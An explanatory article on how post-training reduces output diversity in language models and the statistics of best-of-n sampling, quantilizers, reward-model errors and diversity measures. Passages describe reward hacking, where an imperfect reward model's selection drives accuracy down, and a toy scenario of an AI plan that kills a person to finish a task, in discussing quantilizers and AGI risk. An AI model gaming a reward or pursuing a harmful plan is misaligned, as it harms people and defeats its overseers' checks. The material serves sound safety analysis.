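# Diversity collapse in post-trained language models and the effective sample size of best-of-n

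## Sampling many answers from a language model and keeping the best

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in response to a prompt. The process is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. To get a better result than a single attempt would give, people often generate many responses and keep the best one. This is called best-of-n sampling, and engineers use it for code, mathematics, formal proofs and ordinary chat. How much it helps depends on how much the responses differ. Most people use models that were trained further after learning to predict text, and these models often give nearly the same answer every time.

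### How a whole response gets a probability

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampling software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit.

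Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a colour. The model gives "dark" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "blue" a probability of 0.5 once "dark" is there, and the end marker 0.9 after "dark blue". The complete response "dark blue" then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, so about nine calls in a hundred will return exactly that. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) gives the general rule for a prompt x and a response y of H tokens:

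P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

The token probabilities sum to one at every step, so their products sum to one over all complete responses. The model and its sampling settings therefore define a probability distribution over whole responses to the prompt, called the output distribution. It is too large to write out in full, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different strings of 100 tokens, but each call to the model draws one response from it.

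Because token probabilities multiply, small changes in them become large changes in the probability of a whole response. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, comes up about once in 1.4 billion calls. If each probability rises to 0.99, the same response comes up in about 13% of calls. Exact repeats are rare even at 0.9 per token, so a model can give much the same content on every call and still almost never produce the same long string twice. For longer texts, a near-copy is therefore better defined as a response with the same content, whatever its wording.

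*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) divides the ways of changing a model's output distribution into those that alter its parameters and those that do not. Sampling temperature is a setting in the generation procedure that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities without changing the parameters. A different prompt also leaves the parameters unchanged, but it gives the model different text to condition on. Training changes the parameters, and therefore the probabilities, but the model still generates text one token at a time.

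### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, usually in three stages. Olmo 3, a family of open models, has a public checkpoint for each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version from a base model initially trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text to the finished models.

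Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, to make those responses more probable. The Olmo variant that reasons before answering learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one. That Olmo variant used about 200,000 pairs.

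In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

These objectives include no term for variety. In *Select and Improve* (2026), SFT maximises the summed log-probability of the demonstrations, and RL then maximises the expected reward, where a correct response gets 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. A model that always gives the same correct response gets the same expected reward of 1 as a model that spreads all its probability over fifty correct responses.

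Many RL recipes penalize moving too far from the starting model. For that reason, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes RL as redistributing probability within the base model's existing distribution. That description is less well supported when there is no penalty, as in the RL stage of the Olmo reasoning model. With or without the penalty, raising the probability of some responses lowers the probability of others.

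Post-training tends to make a model's responses to the same prompt less varied, an effect called diversity collapse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on a story-writing prompt, and the tuned versions write less varied stories. Karouzos and colleagues found the same effect across 15 tasks. The two Olmo lines that went through all three stages kept little more than a third of the base model's variety in meaning.

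### Drawing n responses and keeping one

In its standard definition, best-of-n draws n responses independently from the model, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest score (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*). The scorer may be a suite of software tests, a reward model trained to predict human preferences, or a person reading the candidates.

Suppose the prompt asks for a program that finds the median of a list, and the scorer is a suite of ten tests. Six sampled programs pass 7, 7, 10, 7, 4 and 7 tests. Best-of-6 returns the third program, while best-of-2 would have returned one that passes seven. The four programs that pass seven tests are near-copies that all mishandle lists of even length, so the sixty test runs covered only three substantially different programs.

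Someone who samples many answers hopes to draw one from a tail, a set of responses that are improbable under a stated distribution, often those with extreme scores. The program that passes all ten tests may be in such a tail. The distribution has to be stated because a response can be rare under one distribution and common under another. Jacobson and colleagues convert each score into the probability that a fresh draw from the same model would score lower, so a response at 0.99 scores higher than 99% of what that model produces for the prompt. The top 1% differs between models. If post-training has made good programs common, a program that ranks in the middle of the new model's outputs might be far out in the base model's tail. Comparisons between models therefore need one fixed reference distribution, usually the base model's.

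For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. With k samples per problem, coverage is called pass@k. To estimate it with little noise, researchers draw a larger number of samples N for each problem, count the correct ones, and compute the probability that a random subset of k contains at least one of them. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, a random subset of 3 misses both with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 0.47, so the problem contributes about 0.53 to pass@3. The pass@k estimate is the average of these probabilities over all problems.

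In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the coding model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct raised its coverage of the software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. Both this model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the study also tested, had already been post-trained. Despite any diversity they had lost, they kept finding correct answers to harder problems as the number of samples grew.

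Best-of-n requires both generating a correct answer and selecting it. On competition-style mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A weak scorer can therefore miss correct answers that the model generated, and even a perfect scorer can choose only from the responses that were sampled.

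Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every string a nonzero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. In practice the number of samples is limited, and the eight Pythia models they tested solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

### A thousand samples and nine hundred near-copies

When a model's diversity collapses, n doesn't show how many different answers the scorer has to choose from. If 900 of 1,000 responses from a post-trained model are near-copies of one answer and the other 100 all differ, the scorer chooses among about 101 distinct answers.

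Suppose a best-of-n sampler draws 1,000 responses, of which 900 are copies of one answer and the other 100 are all different. The user is billed for 1,000 responses, but they contain only 101 distinct answers. An entropy-based count, which weights each answer by how often it comes up, gives a little over two. All three figures are arithmetically correct, and each could be called the "effective" number of samples, a term with several conflicting formal definitions. The commentary *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that loss of diversity makes correct answers harder to find and best-of sampling less effective. That is a plausible reading of the 900 copies, but the commentary does not measure how much less a sampler can find.

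The effective sample size matters for arguments about advanced AI which hold that picking the best of many human-like plans will eventually produce an extreme one. These arguments developed around the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, for example actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, and picks at random from the top fraction. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a pick from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on the trusted distribution itself, and a pick from the top 1% at most 100 times. A comment in *Explained Simply* suggests a practical shortcut, which is to sample N actions from a language model and take the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that more samples make the search both more powerful and more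 dangerous, because it returns plans that are less and less likely under the human-like distribution. *The murderous shortcut* illustrates the possible danger with a toy model in which an AI must lay 75 bricks in a row beside a clumsy person who will knock the tower over if any brick wobbles. At each step, the AI has a 10^-20 chance of killing him. More than 99% of the plans that complete the tower include the killing. But the model assumes success, and by its own probabilities only about one plan in 10^42 succeeds, so no realistic number of draws would find one. Rob Bensinger's argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is different because it imagines a random successful plan from all the plans that anyone could write down, without favouring human ones. Where the argument does rest on sampling, n measures how far the search goes. If 1,000 plans from a post-trained model count as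 only 101, or as two, both the danger and the usefulness would seem to shrink accordingly.

### Repeated calls are independent draws

Separate calls to a language model produce independent samples, so dependence between samples does not explain the 900 near-copies. The parameters stay fixed during sampling, and each call starts from the same prompt, with fresh random numbers and no access to the other calls' outputs. Each response is therefore a new draw from the same output distribution. Jacobson and colleagues rely on this independence when they note that all n responses can be generated in parallel.

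The near-copies show that the model's distribution is concentrated, with about 0.9 of its probability on one answer. They are not evidence that the samples influence one another. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten will likewise show about 900 heads in 1,000 independent tosses. Because the samples are independent, the estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of only about 0.01.

Some procedures break independence. If a single prompt asks for ten ideas in one response, the model writes each idea with the earlier ones in its context, so the later ideas depend on them. The same holds when a user continues a conversation or pastes old answers into a new prompt. A fixed random seed, which makes the software repeat the same random choices, can make 1,000 calls return the same response. Deciding when to stop based on earlier scores is a milder case. In the two-stage method of Jacobson and colleagues,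 the number of draws depends on the results of the first batch, but every response in the second batch is still a fresh draw from the same distribution.

Because the 1,000 calls were separate and used the same prompt and settings, each draw had the same chance of producing any given rare response, and the 900 near-copies did not lower that chance for the other 100. Post-training may have made the chance smaller or larger than it was under the base model. We can't tell which from the near-copies alone, because their share gives an estimate of the common answer's probability but not of how the remaining tenth is divided among other responses.

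## How far into a tail n samples reach

Let p be the probability that one response from a model falls in a given tail, for example the set of programs that pass every test. One response misses the tail with probability 1 − p. Separate calls are independent, so n responses all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Tail reach, the probability of at least one hit, is what remains:

tail reach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

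With 1,000 samples, at least one is almost certain to land in a tail whose probability p is 1 in 100. The chance is 63% when p is 1 in 1,000, 9.5% when p is 1 in 10,000, and 1% when p is 1 in 100,000. Once p is well below 1/n, making the tail ten times rarer makes a hit nearly ten times less likely.

The chance of a hit depends only on n and p, the total probability of the tail. A thousand good programs with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each are therefore as easy to hit as one good program with a probability of 1 in 100. The variety of the other responses makes no difference. If a model gives 0.3% of its probability to the tail, 1,000 samples have a 95% chance of a hit, whether the model gives 90% to one mediocre answer or spreads the rest over a million mediocre answers.

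### How many samples a hit takes

For small p, the chance that all n samples miss, (1 − p)^n, is very close to e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of hits. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the chance of missing must fall to 0.05, which happens when np is ln 20, or about 3. That takes about 3/p samples, and for p = 0.01 the exact number is 299. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p samples.

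*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this arithmetic in a proof to show that an output with probability at least 3/N appears among N samples with probability above 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. In the proof, that output makes best-of-n perform worse when it appears, so the rule applies to unwanted responses as well as wanted ones.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose p is 0.02 for one prompt and zero for another, so the average is 0.01. With 300 samples each, the first prompt almost certainly gets a hit and the second never does, so the average tail reach is about 50%. Putting the average p into the formula would give 95%. Extra samples help less as tail reach approaches one, so an average p overstates average tail reach whenever prompts differ in difficulty.

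### What finding nothing rules out

If none of the n responses falls in the tail, p may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large. With p = 0.01, 300 misses in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, and with a larger p they would be even rarer. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 misses, the bound is about 0.003.

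The 95% means that someone who applies the rule to many tails will set the bound below the true p in at most 5% of cases. This holds only if they define each tail before looking at the responses, because afterwards anyone can get zero hits by choosing something that happens to be missing.

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per programming problem from each of eight Pythia models and found no correct ones, so the rule bounds the chance of a correct sample at 0.0003 for each model and problem. Pooling problems gives a tighter bound on the average. If a model fails 100 problems in this way, none of its million samples is correct, and the average p over those problems is at most about 3 in a million. No number of failures can show that p is zero, though. Evidence that a harmful response has a probability below one in a million requires about 3 million samples without one.

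### How much probability is still unseen

The rule of three applies only to a tail defined in advance. A user may instead want to know the total probability of all the answers that have not come up yet, which statisticians call the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of answers that came up exactly once, divided by n.

To see why this works, set one response aside and check whether its answer also occurs among the other n − 1. The answer is new to the others only if it came up once in the whole sample. The share of such responses therefore estimates the chance that a fresh draw will bring a new answer. In symbols, an answer with probability pᵢ comes up exactly once in n draws with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all answers and dividing by n gives

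Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

For the 1,000 responses with 900 copies of one answer and 100 that all differ, the estimate is 100/1,000 = 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.01, so the next response has roughly a 10% chance of being a new answer. If the other 100 responses were instead fifty answers that came up twice each, no answer would have come up exactly once. The estimate would then be zero, and further sampling would probably produce very few new answers.

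Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the unseen answers, but not how that probability is divided among them or how well any of them would score. A missing mass of 0.1 could consist of a thousand answers with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, or a million answers with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same answer. If the user compares long texts word for word, almost every response is unique, so the estimate is close to one even for a model that repeats the same idea every time.

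### Best-of-n raises a probability at most n-fold

Once the samples are in, the scorer picks one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a response y, assuming that no two different responses have the same score. Let F be the probability that a fresh draw scores at most as high as y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score at most as high as y and at least one of them is y itself:

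P(best-of-n returns y) = F^n − (F⁻)^n

F and F⁻ differ by p(y), the original probability of y. The slope of t^n is at most n between 0 and 1, so F^n − (F⁻)^n is at most n × p(y). Best-of-n therefore cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was. There is also a shorter argument that covers ties. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, which has probability at most n × p(y). *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the same bound.

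Only the very best responses become nearly n times as likely. When each individual response has a low probability, best-of-n multiplies that probability by about n × u^(n−1), where u is the probability that a single sample scores lower. With n = 100, the factor is close to 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. Responses below roughly the 95.5th percentile become less likely than in a single sample.

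The limit holds for any scorer, however bad. If the model produces a plan once in a billion draws, best-of-100 returns that plan at most once in 10 million runs, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else.

### The quantilizer has a similar limit

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, as ranked by a proxy score. It also limits how much more likely any action can become, to at most 1/q times its base probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact probabilities. Each action inside the fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, an action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, and all lower-ranked actions get zero.

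The cost limits in MIRI's summary follow from this. Suppose each action has a hidden cost of zero or more, with an average of k under the base distribution. The quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its base weight, so its average cost is at most k/q. By the same argument, the average cost of best-of-n is at most n × k. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore both guarantee an average cost of at most 100k.

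Taylor also proved that if a designer knows only the average hidden cost of the base distribution, and hidden benefits have an upper limit, then some quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result. Carey shows that this result depends on the limit on benefits. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, the average can be harmless even when some actions have enormous costs, because equally large benefits cancel them out. A quantilizer might select only the costly actions, so imitating the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

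Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading proxy scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy score by leaning forward, but its true score depended on how far and how long it hopped. Reinforcement learning on the proxy produced high proxy scores but poor true performance in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of those two, a pinball game. The evidence that quantilizing improves on the base distribution in practice is therefore weak.

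Repeated selection weakens the limit because the factors multiply. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this is part of the reason. A system that makes ten choices, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of choices up to 10^10 times as likely as the base distribution would. Similarly, best-of-n over ten complete plans raises the probability of any plan at most tenfold, but building a plan in ten steps and picking the best of ten candidates at each step can raise it by a factor of up to 10^10.

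*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that designers will accept such limits. It argues that weaker optimization restricts all planning and execution, even where there is no danger, and that the lost performance makes this an inefficient safety measure.

### How far best-of-n moves the whole distribution

The n-fold bound covers the largest change in any one probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the overall change. For each response that best-of-n might return, researchers divide its probability under best-of-n by its original probability and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often best-of-n returns each response. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

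If every response is rare and all scores differ, the factor at percentile u is n × u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Averaged over the responses that best-of-n returns, log u is −1/n. The divergence is then

log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 100 this is 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, and at n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were exact. They also proved that the true divergence can be far smaller when outputs repeat. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. The better output can at most double in probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

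The same reasoning applies to any concentrated model. If the best output has a probability of 0.9, best-of-n can raise that probability only to one, so the divergence stays below log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate while n times the probability of the returned output is well below one. When that product is well above one, the gap between the formula and the true divergence can be arbitrarily large. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over L outputs, the true divergence levels off once n reaches about L.

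In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the divergence soon reaches a plateau, because the samples almost always include the best of the four common outputs but rarely include the rare one. It rises again when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. Drawing more samples can therefore seem useless over a wide range of n before it produces a better output.

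These gaps also occur with real models. Beirami and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as a request for the capital of France, the formula's value was already far too high at about 20 samples.

When samples are near-copies with different wording, each exact string may be so rare that the formula is nearly right for strings. If the scorer prefers some wordings to others, best-of-n moves a lot of probability between versions of the same answer. Grouping the strings by content can't increase the divergence and may bring it close to zero. A large divergence between strings therefore doesn't prove that best-of-n found different ideas.

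Beirami and colleagues also analysed drawing responses until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction q of the distribution reaches that score, this procedure is a quantilizer and takes 1/q draws on average. The table compares it with best-of-n when every response is rare and all scores differ.

| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase in a probability | 100-fold | 100-fold |
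| Chance that the result is in the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Average percentile of the result | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Draws needed | 100 | 100 on average |

The quantilizer gets a better result for the same number of draws but moves further from the original distribution. At the same divergence as best-of-100, 3.6 nats, its average percentile would be 98.7, slightly below that of best-of-100.

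### How the best score grows with n

A response's percentile doesn't show how much better it is than the others. The 99.9th percentile may be far above the 99th or barely above it, depending on how the scores are distributed. The table gives the expected highest score among n samples for four distributions. The last is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x² for x above 1.

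| n | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 177 |

For Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest of n scores grows roughly like μ + σ√(2 log n). This approximation is too high at realistic sample sizes. At n = 1,000, it gives 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, while the true value is 3.24. Each tenfold increase in n also adds less than the one before. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61. Because σ multiplies the term that grows with n, a model with a lower mean and a wider spread can overtake one with a higher mean and a narrower spread when n is large.

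If scores have a maximum, further samples cannot raise the best score once one response reaches it, as when a program passes all ten tests in a suite. With a scorer that gives only 0 or 1, the expected best score equals the tail reach.

In the Pareto column, where scores are heavy-tailed, taking a hundred times as many samples multiplies the best score by about ten, and there is no ceiling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases between the Gaussian and the Pareto. When the chance of exceeding a score t falls like e^(−t^θ), the expected maximum grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Gaussian tails correspond to θ = 2 and exponential tails to θ = 1. With θ = 0.5, the expected maximum grows like (log n)^2.

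Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a classical theorem to explain why so few patterns occur. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Gaussian and exponential scores lead to the first, heavy-tailed scores such as the Pareto to the second, and many bounded scores to the third. For large n, only the upper tail of the score distribution matters.

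### When the scorer makes mistakes

With a perfect scorer, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one sample is a hit. A learned reward model sometimes gives a wrong answer a high score, and best-of-n can then select that answer over a correct one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* uses the n-fold bound to show that the reward model's average error in comparing pairs of responses grows by at most a factor of n. With n = 100, the bound still allows an error rate of 1% to grow to 100%. Plurality voting needs no scores, but with many samples it returns the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

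Yano and colleagues use a tail-competition analysis to explain when more samples help and when they hurt on problems with right and wrong answers. If a share p of the model's responses is correct, n samples contain about np correct responses and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response scores higher than every wrong one, so for large n the outcome depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

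Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random correct response outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. As n grows, accuracy tends towards one if correct answers have the stronger upper tail of reward scores, and towards zero if wrong answers do. A reward model can therefore be reliable on typical pairs and still fail when n is large. Accuracy then rises before it falls, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. In the opposite case, accuracy falls and later recovers.

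Suppose that both groups have Gaussian scores. Correct answers have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have μw and σw. The highest scores in the two groups are roughly μc + σc√(2 log n) and μw + σw√(2 log n). If the correct answers have the higher mean and the wrong answers the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up when these two expressions are equal. Solving for n gives the crossover:

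n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.25, the best correct and best wrong scores are about equal at n = exp(1/0.125) = e^8, or about 3,000. For example, suppose the correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. At n = e^8, √(2 log n) is exactly 4, so the best correct score is about 1 + 4 = 5 and the best wrong score is about 1.25 × 4 = 5.

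The crossover n* is extremely sensitive to the spread gap. It rises to about 270,000 if the gap is 0.2 instead of 0.25, and falls to about 7 if the gap is 0.5. Small errors in estimating the spreads therefore make n* hard to predict.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate of where the wrong answers catch up, and they distinguish it from the n that gives the highest accuracy. The two can be far apart, as they are in the worked example. If half of all responses are correct, integrating over the full score distributions gives an accuracy of about 74% with 20 to 50 samples, 63% with 3,000 and 52% with 30,000. The best n is therefore a few dozen, and accuracy starts falling long before 3,000 samples. In Yano and colleagues' own simulations, n* matched the best number of samples well, so the size of the discrepancy depends on the parameters.

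Tail reach sets only an upper limit on the accuracy of best-of-n, and the same example shows that accuracy can fall far short of it. At the most favourable score, about 2.8, the odds that a response is correct are three times the odds before scoring. At every other score they improve by less or get worse. If one response in ten is correct, 29 samples have a 95% chance of containing a correct answer, but best-of-n with this scorer cannot exceed an accuracy of about 25% at any n.

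Even when correct answers have the stronger tail, best-of-n with an imperfect scorer improves slowly as n grows. If p is the chance that a single sample is correct, the chance of failure falls like e^(−np) with a perfect scorer, but only roughly like a power of n with an imperfect scorer and Gaussian scores.

### Tests with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested their analysis on responses collected by Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 samples for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems cover mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the responses, and the researchers simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing subsets. Accuracy rose quickly with n under a perfect scorer, but with the real reward models it often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

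The score statistics mostly fit the pattern that leads to reward hacking. Yano and colleagues report them for the six reward models on three benchmark-model pairs. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions came from Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen3. On individual problems, both patterns held together in about 71% of cases.

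That 71% doesn't mean best-of-n fails on most problems at realistic sample sizes. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, average accuracy over all problems rose from 31.5% at 32 samples to 34.3% at 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 19.0% to 5.7%. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as accuracy on some problems falls. For many of the other problems, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 samples.

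The Gaussian assumption may also be wrong for many problems. The researchers fitted distributions to the scores that one reward model gave to Pythia-12B's correct answers to mathematics problems. A Gaussian passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in 47% of cases, compared with 81% for a distribution that allows skew and heavier tails. The formula for n* holds only for Gaussian scores, but the general argument about competing tails does not depend on them.

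Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the other Gaussian is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With the Allen Institute's reward model and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule reduced compute by 32% and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems with reward hacking, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.6%, well below the 19.0% that plain best-of-n reached on those problems with 32 samples.

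## What effective sample size means for repeated sampling

The 1,000 responses with 900 near-copies contained 101 distinct answers by one count and about two by another. By one common definition of effective sample size, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about two independent samples. These figures measure different things, and some of them give no information about the tails of a distribution.

### When two outputs count as the same

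Any count of distinct outputs needs a rule for when two outputs are the same. The strictest rule requires identical wording. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) applied it to machine translation, checking each new translation against earlier ones of the same text. With two translations from separate calls, the duplicate rate was already about 0.9. Exact matching suits short outputs but finds almost no duplicates among long ones. A looser measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams.

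Another rule compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so the distance between two lists indicates how similar the texts are. To get a count, the user has to choose an embedding model and a cut-off.

Two outputs can have the same logical content in different wording, as with 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, used VerifyBench, a benchmark for deciding whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. A standard rule-based checker gets only 66.95% of the easier cases right, and it fails mainly on answers that are algebraically equivalent to the reference but written differently. Researchers who study mathematics problems often compare only final answers, so two solutions that reach 42 by different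 routes count as one.

For programs and plans, the most useful rule may be to count two samples as the same if they have the same consequences. Under this rule, two sorting programs that use different algorithms are the same if they return the same output for every input. Nobody can check every input, so in practice people rely on test suites, which have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

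These rules can disagree in either direction. The two sorting programs share little wording but have the same consequences. Conversely, a program that finds the median correctly may differ by a single line from one that mishandles lists of even length. These two programs have nearly the same wording and probably nearly the same embedding, but only the first passes every test.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest where one species makes up most of the trees. Their usual solution is a family of measures called Hill numbers. If the outputs of a model have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hill number of order q is

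D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

When a distribution has k equally likely outputs, every Hill number equals k. When the probabilities are uneven, a Hill number of k means the distribution is as diverse, at that order, as one with k equally likely outputs. Ecologists therefore call Hill numbers effective numbers of species, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains.

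The order q sets how much weight rare outputs get. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) describes the special cases. Order 0 counts every possible output equally. Order 1, the limit as q approaches 1, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy and weights each output by its probability. Order 2 is the inverse Simpson number, 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the probability that two independent draws give the same output. Infinite order depends only on the most common output.

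Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and ten other answers with probability 0.01 each.

| Order | Formula | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of possible outputs | 11 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 1.23 |
| infinite | 1/(largest pᵢ) | 1.11 |

If a model gives one answer with probability 90% and ten others with probability 1% each, 100 samples will almost certainly include the common answer. Each rare answer appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so on average the samples contain 6.3 of the ten rare answers, and about 7 of the 11 answers altogether. The inverse Simpson number is 1.2 however many samples are drawn. A model with two equally likely answers has a higher inverse Simpson number, 2, but can never produce a third answer.

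The inverse Simpson number is low because two draws from the first model match 81% of the time. It describes a pair of samples accurately but gives little information about what a hundred samples contain.

Counting the distinct outputs in a growing sample avoids this problem, but slower growth in the count is weak evidence of a limit on diversity. Growth slows for every fixed distribution, even one with infinitely many outputs, because the expected missing mass shrinks with each draw. In the example with 11 answers, the second draw has a 19% chance of being new and the hundredth has a 4% chance. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found this slowing in Qwen3 models and interpreted it as a sign of an upper bound on diversity.

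### The Vendi score

Hill numbers treat two outputs as either identical or completely different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced a measure that allows degrees of similarity. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and, in the simplest case, 0 for completely different ones. For n samples, the similarities of all pairs form an n × n table, or matrix. Dividing it by n and computing its eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that characterise a matrix, gives n values that are never negative and add up to one. The Vendi score treats them as probabilities λᵢ and takes the exponential of their entropy:

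Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 when all samples are identical and n when all are completely different. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is therefore 2 when s is 0, about 1.75 when s is 0.5, and about 1.22 when s is 0.9.

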